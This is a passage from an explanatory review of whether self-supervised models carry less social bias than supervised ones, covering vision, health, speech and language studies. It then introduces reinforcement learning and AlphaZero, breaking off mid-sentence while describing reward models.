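| Human label, largest SEER | 93.0 | 87.3 | 57.2 | 59.8 |

This time the control supports the argument about labels, because SwAV used the same pictures as the supervised model and produced almost no animal labels. However, the result depends on the test. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues found that on a second collection, which shows people in everyday scenes, models pretrained on Instagram were among the worst for harmful labels, whether or not they had learned from hashtags. The supervised model also became more competitive on both collections when the network was smaller.

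The largest SEER model labelled about nine in ten women as human but fewer than six in ten men. The supervised model did far worse overall, but its scores for women and men of similar skin tone differed by at most 8 points. Goyal, Duval and colleagues suggest that SEER's gap arose because its training images from Instagram included more women. Part of the gap may also come from how they grouped the labels, because they put "beard" and "makeup" in a separate category, and men received labels from that category much more often.

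The last test used photographs of everyday objects from 289 households in 54 countries. A model scored a hit if its five best guesses included the object's name. The supervised model's hit rate was 48.3% in low-income homes and 77.9% in high-income homes, a gap of 29.6 points. The largest SEER model scored 59.7% and 86.6%, so the gap narrowed only to 26.9 points.

Goyal, Duval and colleagues emphasise that SEER raised accuracy by 24% for the poorest households and 11% for the richest, relative to each group's baseline. But it removed a larger share of the errors in high-income homes (39%) than in low-income homes (22%). The supervised model failed 2.3 times as often in poor homes as in rich ones, and for SEER the ratio was 3.0. Poor households gained from SEER, but whether the model became more equal depends on the measure.

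Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues defend comparing models trained on such different amounts of data. They argue that self-supervision is meant to use data that would be too expensive to label, so holding the amount fixed would remove its main advantage. That is reasonable for a developer choosing between finished models, but the comparison does not show that labels caused the supervised model's bias.

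### Health records and phone sensors

Yfantidou and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly. On each of three datasets, they trained two versions of the same small network, one with labels from the start and the other by contrastive learning before fine-tuning with labels. They tried more than 100 models, varying which of the network's three main layers the fine-tuning could change. In the best self-supervised version, the middle layer stayed fixed.

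The table reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset and task | AUC, supervised | AUC, self-supervised | Parity deviation, supervised | Parity deviation, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC: death in hospital, from intensive-care records | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
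| MESA: asleep or awake, from wrist sensors | 0.830 | 0.811 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| GLOBEM: depression, from phone and activity data | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Parity deviation is the researchers' own measure of unfairness. They divide a rate in one group by the same rate in another and take the distance from 1:

parity deviation = |1 − rate in group A / rate in group B|

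On MIMIC, for example, the supervised model's false-positive rate for one sex was 1.34 times its rate for the other, a deviation of 0.34 from 1. The self-supervised model's ratio was 1.18, a deviation of 0.18. Yfantidou and colleagues calculated five such ratios, covering different kinds of error and the overall share of positive predictions, and counted deviations below 0.2 as fair. The gain of "up to 30%" they report is the drop from 0.23 to 0.17 on GLOBEM.

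GLOBEM is weak evidence, because neither model detected depression much better than chance. A model that guesses at random treats all groups alike, so fairness means little at that accuracy. The self-supervised model also did much worse than the supervised one for users with disabilities, with an AUC of 0.323 compared with 0.613. However, there were few such users, and both figures are very uncertain.

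MIMIC is a better test, and the reported gain there was 13%, but some ratios worsened. For example, among patients the model predicted would survive, the share who died became more unequal between insurance groups, with the ratio rising from 1.79 to 2.01. A simple average of the 25 deviations calculated from the published ratios is 0.256 for the supervised model and 0.251 for the self-supervised one, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how one combines the deviations.

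Another problem is that the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served insurance groups fell from 0.20 to 0.16 mainly because the model became less accurate for patients who paid for themselves (0.983 to 0.944). AUC did not improve for patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes (0.788 to 0.786), or for Black patients (0.762 to 0.759).

If labels were the main source of bias, the version that kept all the pretrained layers fixed should have been the fairest, because labels influenced it least. It did better on several measures for age and insurance, but its false-positive rate for one sex was 2.19 times its rate for the other, the worst ratio of the three models. Yfantidou and colleagues warn against concluding that self-supervision is inherently fair, since pretraining can absorb bias from the data and fine-tuning can add more. Their results better support a narrower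 claim about scarce labels. On MIMIC, once each ethnic group had at least 40 labelled examples, the self-supervised model became fairer with less labelled data than the supervised one.

### Skin lesions

Most public collections of skin-condition photographs contain mainly light skin, so they are an obvious place to look for the same benefit. In *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, Seth and Pai (2024) used two of these collections, ISIC-2019 and Fitzpatrick17k. They pretrained networks without labels on one collection, using four contrastive or related methods and two that hide parts of the picture. They then fine-tuned the networks on the same collection or the other and compared the results with those of supervised networks.

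Pretraining improved accuracy, raising the average AUC by 0.065 with the contrastive and related methods and by 0.037 with the masking methods. Seth and Pai conclude that it also made the models less fair, but their figures hardly support a conclusion in either direction. Their main measure of fairness is the difference between a model's highest and lowest rates of diagnosis across skin tones. This difference rose by 0.01 with the contrastive and related methods and fell by 0.012 with masking, but in both cases the spread between experiments was at least twice the change. A second measure, based on the ratio of the same rates, improved on average with both groups of methods.

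These measures also do not show whether a model performs worse for some groups. A model counts as fair if it gives each diagnosis equally often to every group. Some skin conditions, including melanoma, are much more common in people with light skin, so an accurate model would count as unfair.

Seth and Pai also report that including more under-represented groups in pretraining improved fairness, and they consider the mix of people in the data more important than the method. This fits the SEER results, but Seth and Pai's own averages are mixed. When they fine-tuned masked models on ISIC-2019, pretraining on Fitzpatrick17k, which has more images of dark skin, reduced the difference in diagnosis rates by 0.017, compared with 0.035 for pretraining on ISIC-2019 itself.

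### Newer comparisons

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled test in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They trained 22 networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital. Some were trained without labels, through contrastive learning, some on labels for 13 findings such as pneumonia, and some by matching X-rays to doctors' written reports. They then froze each network, used labels to train a simple classifier for each finding, and tested the classifiers at two hospitals that record patients' race.

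Averaged over the two hospitals, the false-positive rate differed significantly between racial groups in 74 of 78 classifiers built on self-supervised networks and in 73 of 78 built on supervised ones. Balancing the racial groups in the pretraining data did not remove the difference. It also appeared in all 13 classifiers built on a network with random weights, so it can arise without any pretraining.

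Lotfinia and colleagues trace the gap to the threshold above which a classifier reports a finding. If one group's scores are higher overall, a shared threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed cases in that group. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, classifiers built on publicly available networks raised false alarms for a median of 28% of X-rays of White patients and 13% of X-rays of Hispanic patients. They also detected 70% of true findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic patients. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, did not differ significantly by race within either hospital. At the first hospital, though, the statistical test would typically have missed AUC differences smaller than about 0.08.

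The type of pretraining did have some effect on the gap. There were 54 cases where matching X-rays to reports differed significantly from either alternative, and it gave the smaller gap in 51 of them. That favours training on doctors' reports, a rich form of human description, over training with no human description. The study also has an important limitation as a test of labels, because all 22 networks started from DINOv3, so even the supervised ones had already had self-supervised pretraining.

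Other work from 2026 gives a mixed picture:

- For speech, *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the most accurate recognisers trained only on labelled speech are less fair than fine-tuned self-supervised ones. It adds that no training technique has yet eliminated the gap between groups of speakers.
- For faces, *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) follows one network through label-free training. A simple classifier on its embeddings predicted whether people had rated a face attractive. Between the 49th and 200th pass through the data, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.8%, while a measure of unequal errors between men and women rose from 3.2% to 31.7%.
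- For brain scans, *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar accuracy across age, sex and race. The main gaps were between makes of scanner, and one make had supplied most of the pretraining data. There was no supervised model for comparison in this analysis.
- Across seven datasets, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that pretrained networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, including for the worst-served groups, but did not consistently have smaller gaps. This concerns pretraining in general, with or without labels.

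The speech findings are the most favourable to self-supervision. The face study gives reason for caution about all such comparisons, because the same method on the same data can look fair or unfair depending on when the researchers stop training.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would pretrain several identical networks from random weights on the same examples, using labels for some networks and not for others. It would then fine-tune them all on the same labelled set and compare accuracy and errors for each group. If labels cause the bias, the networks pretrained without them should have smaller gaps between groups on most datasets. If the data causes it, the gaps should depend much more on the choice of dataset than on whether pretraining used labels.

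The comparison between SwAV and supervised training on ImageNet has this form, but it covers one dataset and its result depends on the measure. Yfantidou and colleagues covered three datasets, but one was too hard for either model and another showed no difference. A better experiment would train models with and without labels on both a narrow and a diverse collection of the same size. It would also repeat every run, because chance differences between runs can look like effects of the method.

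At least one of the datasets should have a label known to be skewed, since removing labels ought to help most there. The hospital data of Obermeyer and colleagues would be suitable. Researchers could train one network to predict patients' costs and another on the same records without labels, then fine-tune both to predict the number of chronic conditions. If the network trained on costs still underestimated how ill Black patients were, and the other did so less, the difference would be due to the label.

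## The view that self-supervised models absorb the bias in their data

Other researchers expect that removing the labels will do little to reduce social bias. Training pushes a self-supervised model to reproduce the patterns in its data, including how people write about and photograph different social groups. On this view, we should expect the wide gender gap that SwAV showed after training on ImageNet pictures without labels. The argument is strongest for language models, where it follows from the loss function.

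### Matching the frequencies in a text

In the earlier example, "she" follows "The nurse said that" in 80% of cases and "he" in the rest, and the best prediction for "she" is 80%. The same rule holds for any share q. If a model gives "she" the probability p, its average loss at that word is:

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only where p = q, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency in the text. Training therefore moves a model that starts with even odds towards the stereotype, even though nobody has labelled nurses as women. Exaggerating the stereotype also raises the loss, from 0.50 when the model gives "she" a probability of 80% to 0.64 when it gives 95%.

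Exaggeration can enter later, when the model writes. A program that always picks the likelier word will write "she" every time, which turns 80% in the text into 100% in the output. Many programs draw words at random instead, but they often sharpen the probabilities first with a setting called the temperature, T:

p′ = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 1, the probability of "she" stays at 80%. It rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.7, 94% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.2.

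The argument is about frequencies in the text, which can differ from those in the world. If women make up a larger share of nurses in novels than in hospitals, a model trained on the novels learns the larger share. The argument also assumes that the model can use the whole context. After "The nurse straightened his tie and said that", nearly every text continues with "he", and a good model will predict that. A weaker model may predict "she" because that word usually follows "nurse".

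The calculation does not apply to every kind of self-supervised learning. Contrastive learning, for example, does not train a network to estimate how often women appear in kitchens, so experiments are needed to find out whether such a network learns stereotyped associations.

### The embedding association test

Most of these experiments adapt the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists devised for people. Participants sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Most people respond faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and the difference in speed measures the association. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a version for word embeddings, which replaces response times with the similarity between embeddings. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*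 (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) extended it to image embeddings.

The test needs two target groups, X and Y, such as words for men and words for women, and two sets of attributes, A and B, such as words for career and family. For each target word w, it calculates how much closer w is to A than to B:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size d compares the two target groups:

d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / standard deviation of s over all targets

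Here is an example with invented similarities, two words in each target group and one word for each attribute:

| Target word | Similarity to "office" | Similarity to "home" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| father | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| she | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| mother | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The mean of s is 0.1 for the male words and −0.3 for the female words. The difference is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.26, and d is 1.55. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

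A large d means that the two groups' values of s overlap little. The difference between the groups can still be small, because dividing every value of s by ten would leave d unchanged.

To check whether a result is due to chance, the researchers regroup the targets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of groupings in which the difference is at least as large as the original one. The four words in the example can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, and even a perfect separation would not be statistically significant.

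Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan applied the test to embeddings learned from billions of words of internet text. They found the harmless preference for flowers, but also racial and gender associations known from tests on people. The embeddings also reflected how many women worked in different occupations. The training used no labels, only which words appear near each other.

### From words to pictures

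Steed and Caliskan tested SimCLRv2 and iGPT, two networks trained on ImageNet's pictures without their labels. SimCLRv2 uses contrastive learning. iGPT treats a picture as a sequence of pixels and predicts the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers used pictures from the original psychological tests where these existed, and otherwise searched for images to match the words in the tests.

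They ran 15 tests of known human biases. This table gives the effect sizes for seven of them, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05. A positive number means the first group is closer to the first attribute.

| Groups and attributes | Images per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men and women; career and family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
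| Men and women; science and liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| Light and dark skin; pleasant and unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| White and Black people; tools and weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Thin and fat people; pleasant and unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| European and African Americans; pleasant and unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |

At least one of the networks reproduced the human bias in 8 of the 15 tests. The other seven tests all had fewer than ten images per group, and Steed and Caliskan think this is why those tests did not detect the bias. A further test supports this explanation for race. With 40 new images per group, iGPT strongly associated White people with pleasant pictures (1.16), whereas the test with six images had shown a weak association in the opposite direction.

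The two networks also differed. Only two of the 15 biases were significant at the 0.05 level in both networks: the link between men and careers, and a link between Arab-Muslims and unpleasant pictures.

Steed and Caliskan attribute the associations to what appears together in photographs. In OpenImages, another collection from the web, pictures of women are more often set in a home or hotel, and pictures of men in industrial or construction scenes. Weddings are among the pleasant images, so if most of the wedding pictures in the training data show White couples, a network could link White people with pleasantness without ever seeing the label "groom". This is plausible, but confirming it would require training networks on altered pictures rather than only testing finished ones.

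The associations can also appear in a network's output. The researchers gave iGPT artificial images of the heads of five women and five men and had it complete each picture eight times. It drew a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of the completions for women. In the completions for men, 7.5% were shirtless or in low-cut tops, and 42.5% wore a suit or other work clothes. Ten faces are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is large.

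### Eleven training methods and an untrained network

Sirotkin and colleagues tested whether the training method affects bias. They applied 39 association tests from Steed and Caliskan's collection to the eleven self-supervised networks whose ImageNet scores appear above. All eleven have the same design and training pictures, so neither can explain differences between them.

The researchers counted a bias as present if p was below 0.01, a threshold at which chance alone would produce about 0.4 detections in 39 tests. They found no biases in the network trained to predict rotations and two in ODC, a clustering method. The contrastive networks had 8 to 12. BYOL and MoCo had more than the supervised network, so removing the labels had not reduced the number of biases in those two.

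Accuracy does not explain the pattern. A network trained to predict the relative position of two patches was one of the least accurate but had one of the highest bias counts. Training time is not an obvious explanation either, since ODC made more than twice as many passes through the data as the contrastive methods. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning strengthens chance resemblances. If a picture of a person and a picture of an object look alike, the contrastive loss tends to bring their embeddings together, while training to predict a rotation is less likely to do this. Their comparison of five contrastive and five other methods gave a p-value of 0.045, which is modest evidence of a difference.

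The researchers then ran the tests on an untrained network with random weights and found many apparent biases there too. For 13 of these, they randomly shuffled the pixels in the pictures of the target groups, leaving only noise with the same mix of colours. Eleven of the 13 biases remained, and some became more significant, including a difference in pleasantness between Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump.

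Sirotkin and colleagues attribute this to brightness. The pleasant pictures, such as sunsets, are brighter on average than the unpleasant ones, and pictures of light skin are brighter than pictures of dark skin. A network that registers only brightness will place light skin nearer to the pleasant pictures. Steed and Caliskan had checked their test by randomly regrouping the flower and insect pictures, and found about as many false alarms as expected. But random regrouping spreads bright pictures evenly over the groups, so the check could not have revealed this problem.

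This weakens the evidence for biases about skin tone and weight, which Sirotkin and colleagues found even in the earliest layers of every trained network. It does not explain all the results. The rotation network was tested on the same bright and dark pictures and showed no biases in its final layer. Contrastive methods randomly alter the colours of their training pictures, which should make a network less sensitive to brightness. But the number of biases found in contrastive networks rose in the deeper layers, where networks represent objects and scenes.

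More recent tests have a similar weakness. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, altered the pictures used to measure gender bias in vision-language models. Masking a tenth of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed the bias scores by up to 43% in versions of CLIP and up to 175% in models that generate text.

### Opposite biases from the same pictures

*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) found that networks trained on the same pictures can have opposite biases. If networks simply copied the associations in their data, their biases should be the same. Vision transformers use the type of network common in language models to process a picture as a sequence of patches. The study lists the five networks below as trained without labels on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. DINO and MSN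 learn to give different views of a picture similar embeddings, while BEiT, iGPT and MAE learn to predict hidden or upcoming parts of a picture.

| Groups and attributes | DINO | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women; career and family | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Others and Arab-Muslims; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| European and African Americans; pleasant and unpleasant | 0.49 | −0.78 | 1.28 | 0.54 | −0.81 |
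| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | −0.12 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| White and Black people; tools and weapons | −0.88 | 0.18 | −1.58 | −1.11 | −1.30 |
| The same with newer tools and weapons | −0.77 | −0.08 | 0.56 | 0.89 | −1.31 |

DINO placed European Americans closer to the pleasant pictures than African Americans, and MAE did the reverse. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that objects appearing together in the training pictures cannot fully explain the bias, and that the training objective affects even its direction. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect this, since it found that networks trained to reconstruct pictures learn markedly different features from networks trained to match views.

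The last three rows suggest some caution about what the scores mean. Steed and Caliskan used flowers and insects to check that the test works, because nearly everyone prefers flowers. BEiT and MAE fail that check badly, even though it uses 35 pictures per group. The scores for BEiT and iGPT also reverse direction when newer pictures of tools and weapons replace the old ones, although the question about race stays the same. Some of the "opposite biases" may therefore be reactions to colour, texture or layout.

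They are not just random variation between networks, though. Brinkmann and colleagues tested MAE in three sizes, and all three scored in the same direction on 14 of the 15 tests. The exception was the test associating men and women with science and liberal arts, where all three scores were close to zero. So a given objective produces repeatable results from the same data, whatever the test measures.

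The link between women and family, tested with 40 pictures per group, appears in all five networks and in SimCLRv2. This link is the best candidate for a bias that comes from the data regardless of the training objective.

Which objectives lead to more bias is less clear. Brinkmann and colleagues found fewer significant biases in networks that match views than in networks that predict parts of a picture, but they tested only three of each. *Social Bias in Vision Transformers* (Tsurumi and Beretta, 2025) applied the same association tests to ten vision transformers. It reports that contrastive models worsen stereotyped associations in their embeddings and that discriminative models amplify biases in both their representations and their decisions. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because Tsurumi and Beretta treat contrastive models separately, while Brinkmann and colleagues count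 them as discriminative. Both studies found a persistent link between gender and career.

### Speech

Most of the image studies did not measure the bias already present in the raw material. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) did so in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*. They tested three kinds of speech network, each pretrained on the same 960 hours of English recordings. The test measured whether recordings of one group of speakers were closer to positive than to negative emotional speech. The researchers then ran the test on standard acoustic measurements of the same recordings, without a network.

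| | Young and old | American and Korean | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| HuBERT | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| MelHuBERT | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Mel spectrogram (energy at each pitch) | −0.32 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| MFCC (a compressed spectrogram) | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The networks linked young, American and female speakers more strongly with positive speech than the acoustic measurements did. The associations tended to be stronger late in pretraining, which suggests that the networks learned them. However, the MFCC score of 0.50 for women and men means that part of the gender association is in the sound itself.

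It is less clear that learning caused MelHuBERT's rise from 0.03 for its input, the Mel spectrogram, to 0.92, because MelHuBERT networks already scored much higher than the others before any training. The shape of a network also mattered. Two versions of Wav2Vec2, each with about 21 million weights, learned from the same recordings with the same objective, but the one with 12 narrow layers scored 0.85 for gender and the one with 3 wide layers scored 0.07.

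### Language models before later training

Chatbots are a poor test of the frequency argument because further training on people's preferences changes what the chatbots write. A base model, which has had only pretraining, is a better test. Few companies publish both their base models and the training text, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and much of the recent work relies on them.

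Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers. Each prompt gave the worker's occupation and whether they had a degree, but not their gender. Another model then classified the worker's gender from names, titles and pronouns. It was right 90.5% of the time on stories where the prompt had stated the gender.

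In nearly all of the 84 occupations checked, the base model made a larger share of workers women than American labour statistics show. Most of its workers were women in some male-dominated occupations, but it kept to the stereotype in others, including the most heavily male ones. The model therefore neither copied the workforce nor made men the default.

This does not refute the frequency argument, which implies only that a model will match its text, whatever the makeup of the workforce. Women may well make up a larger share of scientists in fiction and biographies than in laboratories. The prompts also matter because they were unfinished first-person descriptions, and texts that begin this way may have an unusual mix of narrators.

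Comparing a model with its own training text is a more direct test. Gadhia and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Thaler and colleagues that traced links between gender and occupation from Dolma, a public text collection, into the first OLMo model with 7 billion weights. The base model amplified the biases in the text, whereas a model that matched the text's frequencies perfectly would have reproduced them at their original strength. The amplification could come from sampling at a low temperature, or from the model relying on the occupation and neglecting the rest of the context. In either case, the data would determine the direction of the bias, and the model and its settings would affect how strong it is.

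Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou point out in *From n-gram to Attention* that research on bias in language models has focused on data quality and has seldom systematically examined where the bias comes from.

### What happens when the data changes

If bias comes from the data, changing the data should change the bias. Brinkmann and colleagues tried this with gender. A program wrote a caption for each ImageNet picture and swapped words such as "man" and "woman", and an image generator then redrew the person to fit the new caption. This produced 159,393 edited pictures, or about one for every eight originals. The researchers trained two networks from scratch, with and without the edited pictures, and measured the link between men and careers:

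| | Original pictures | With edited pictures added |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| MAE | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The edited pictures reduced the association in MoCo but not in MAE, whose accuracy on a separate image test fell from 82.9% to 71.2%. When the researchers briefly trained finished networks further on the edited pictures alone, BEiT's score fell from 0.65 to 0.45, MoCo's barely changed, and MAE's rose slightly again.

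A more radical option is to remove people from the data altogether. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) did this in *PASS*, starting with a collection of 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They kept those with a permissive licence, used software to discard pictures containing people, and allowed at most 80 pictures per photographer. Paid annotators then looked for remaining people, names, number plates and offensive content. The final set has 1,440,191 pictures, slightly more than ImageNet.

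Pretraining on PASS instead of ImageNet reduces accuracy only slightly on many tasks, including some that involve people. After fine-tuning, a MoCo v2 network pretrained on PASS scored 64.9 at estimating body poses, compared with 65.0 for one pretrained on ImageNet. It did worse at classifying ImageNet's own pictures (59.5% against 67.5%), partly because the other network had already been trained on pictures of that kind.

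PASS removes one source of stereotyped associations, since a network cannot learn to link women with kitchens from pictures without women. It also avoids the stereotypes that search engines and lists of categories bring in, because Asano and colleagues used neither to choose the pictures. But the pictures come mainly from the United States, Europe and Japan, so a network may still recognise household objects less well in poorer countries. Pictures of poorer countries may come from tourists who look for stereotypical scenes. Asano and colleagues stress that PASS is "by no means bias-free" and warn against treating it as a guarantee of fairness.

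Pretraining on PASS also does not prevent a network from learning bias during fine-tuning. A developer who wants the network to detect people must fine-tune it on pictures of them, and those pictures can contain any of the biases that PASS left out. A network pretrained on PASS might also fail an association test about skin tone, as the untrained network did, because the test pictures differ in brightness. Running the test for career and family on networks pretrained with and without pictures of people would be more informative.

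The largest comparison of datasets concerns CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted the effect sizes, while the number of weights, the network design and the amount of data had no significant effect. Effect sizes were lowest in models trained on datasets such as CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with "person". They were highest in models trained on a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality, averaging 0.61 more than with CC12M. Filters meant to improve accuracy may therefore strengthen stereotypes.

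The study's measure of bias is broad, however. Two of its five kinds of test concern flowers and insects or musical instruments and weapons, where a high score suggests a competent model. On those tests, effect sizes rose with accuracy (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82). The effect of filtering may therefore come partly from the models learning ordinary associations better.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also found that a model's training data matters more than its size. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which was trained with the same objective on different pictures and captions. A larger network reduced gender bias in CLIP but increased both gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP. Such differences can affect users, as Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* that biases in a model's embeddings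 carry over into the pictures it retrieves for a written description.

The CLIP studies varied only the data, and Sirotkin and colleagues varied only the training method, so each could find only the effect of what it varied. The small experiment with edited pictures varied both. Switching from MoCo to MAE changed the link between men and careers by 0.75 on the original pictures, while adding the edited ones changed it by at most 0.21. A more thorough change to the data might have had a larger effect, and both networks kept the stereotype. In image models, then, the data seems to supply the association, and the objective seems to have a large effect on how strongly the embeddings express it. The data probably accounts for more of the bias in language models, because their objective is to match it.

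## How reinforcement learning works and how it became competitive

The self-supervised models above learned from text, pictures and recordings that existed before training began, whereas in reinforcement learning the program's own actions produce the data. Researchers long used the method mainly for games and control problems, but since 2025 it has also been a standard way to teach language models to reason.

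### States, actions and rewards

Chess provides a simple example. The state is the position on the board, and an action is a legal move. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or for any move that does not end the game. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards:

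G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. If γ is 1, the return in chess is the result of the game.

Training looks for the policy with the highest average return. Policy-gradient methods do this by changing the network's weights in this direction:

average of (G − b) × ∇ ln π(a | s)

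Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction that raises that probability fastest, and b is a baseline, such as the average return. So an action becomes more likely if it led to a better result than usual and less likely if it led to a worse one.

Suppose a program chooses between moves A and B, and gives A the probability 1/(1 + e^−z), the formula used for the lender's model. With z at 0, each move has a probability of 0.5. The baseline is 0, and the program plays A and wins, so the return is 1. The slope of ln π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a step of size 1 moves z to 0.5 and raises the probability of A to 0.62. If the program had lost, for a return of −1, z would have moved to −0.5 and the probability would have fallen to 0.38.

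Supervised training would have taken the same step as the winning program's training if somebody had labelled A as the right move. In reinforcement learning, the result of the game decides whether A counts as right. This is a cruder signal than a label, because a win also makes the program more likely to repeat any blunders it made in that game. Good moves lead to wins more often than bad ones, but this only becomes clear over many games, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs so much experience.

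### Exploration

A labelled example gives the right answer even if the model would never have chosen it, whereas a reward gives information only about the action the program tried. The policy therefore determines which data the program collects, so the data change as the policy changes.

Always choosing the option with the best record so far can leave a program stuck with a worse one. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which works 60% of the time, or route B, which works 80% of the time. It tries each once, then always takes the route with the higher success rate. There is a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that A works and B fails on the first try. B's success rate then stays at zero while A's stays above zero, so the robot takes A on every later trip and more trips don't correct the mistake.

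The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best. If the robot picks a route at random on one trip in ten, it takes B about 50 times in its next 1,000 trips, enough to learn that B is better. The risks of exploration are low in a game or a simulation but higher when the actions affect people. A lender, for example, would have to lend to some applicants it would normally reject.

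### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, in which a system's opponents are copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that starts from a network with random weights:

1. The network takes a position and proposes moves by giving each a probability. It also predicts the result of the game as a number v between −1 and 1.
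2. A search improves on the proposal. It plays out many continuations, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom tried. The share of continuations that begin with each move becomes a new set of probabilities.
3. The program picks its move from these improved probabilities and repeats the process for the other side until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
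4. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals come closer to the search's probabilities and its predictions come closer to the results. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The loss in the last step is:

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here p is the network's set of probabilities and π is the search's. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose there are three legal moves and the search plays out 100 continuations (the numbers are invented):

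| Move | Network's probability | Continuations | Search's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 70 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the network predicted 0.1 and the player won, the first term of AlphaZero's loss is 0.9², or 0.81. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss. It is 1.14 here, and would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network gave the same probabilities as the search. AlphaZero in effect makes its own labels, taking the moves from the search and the results from the rules of the game.

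The designers added random noise to the network's proposals to make sure the program explored. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games.

In the final results, reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the system trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. It beat the shogi champion Elmo in 91.2% of games, and in Go it beat its own predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, in 61%. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

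During training, AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings without having seen a human game. A program can therefore behave like people without having copied them, because the problem itself sometimes favours the same solution.

### Rewards for text

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action is the next token. The reward usually comes at the end, for the whole answer. The difficulty is deciding what the reward should be, since no rules determine whether a letter or a summary has succeeded.

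One solution is to learn the reward from human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is:

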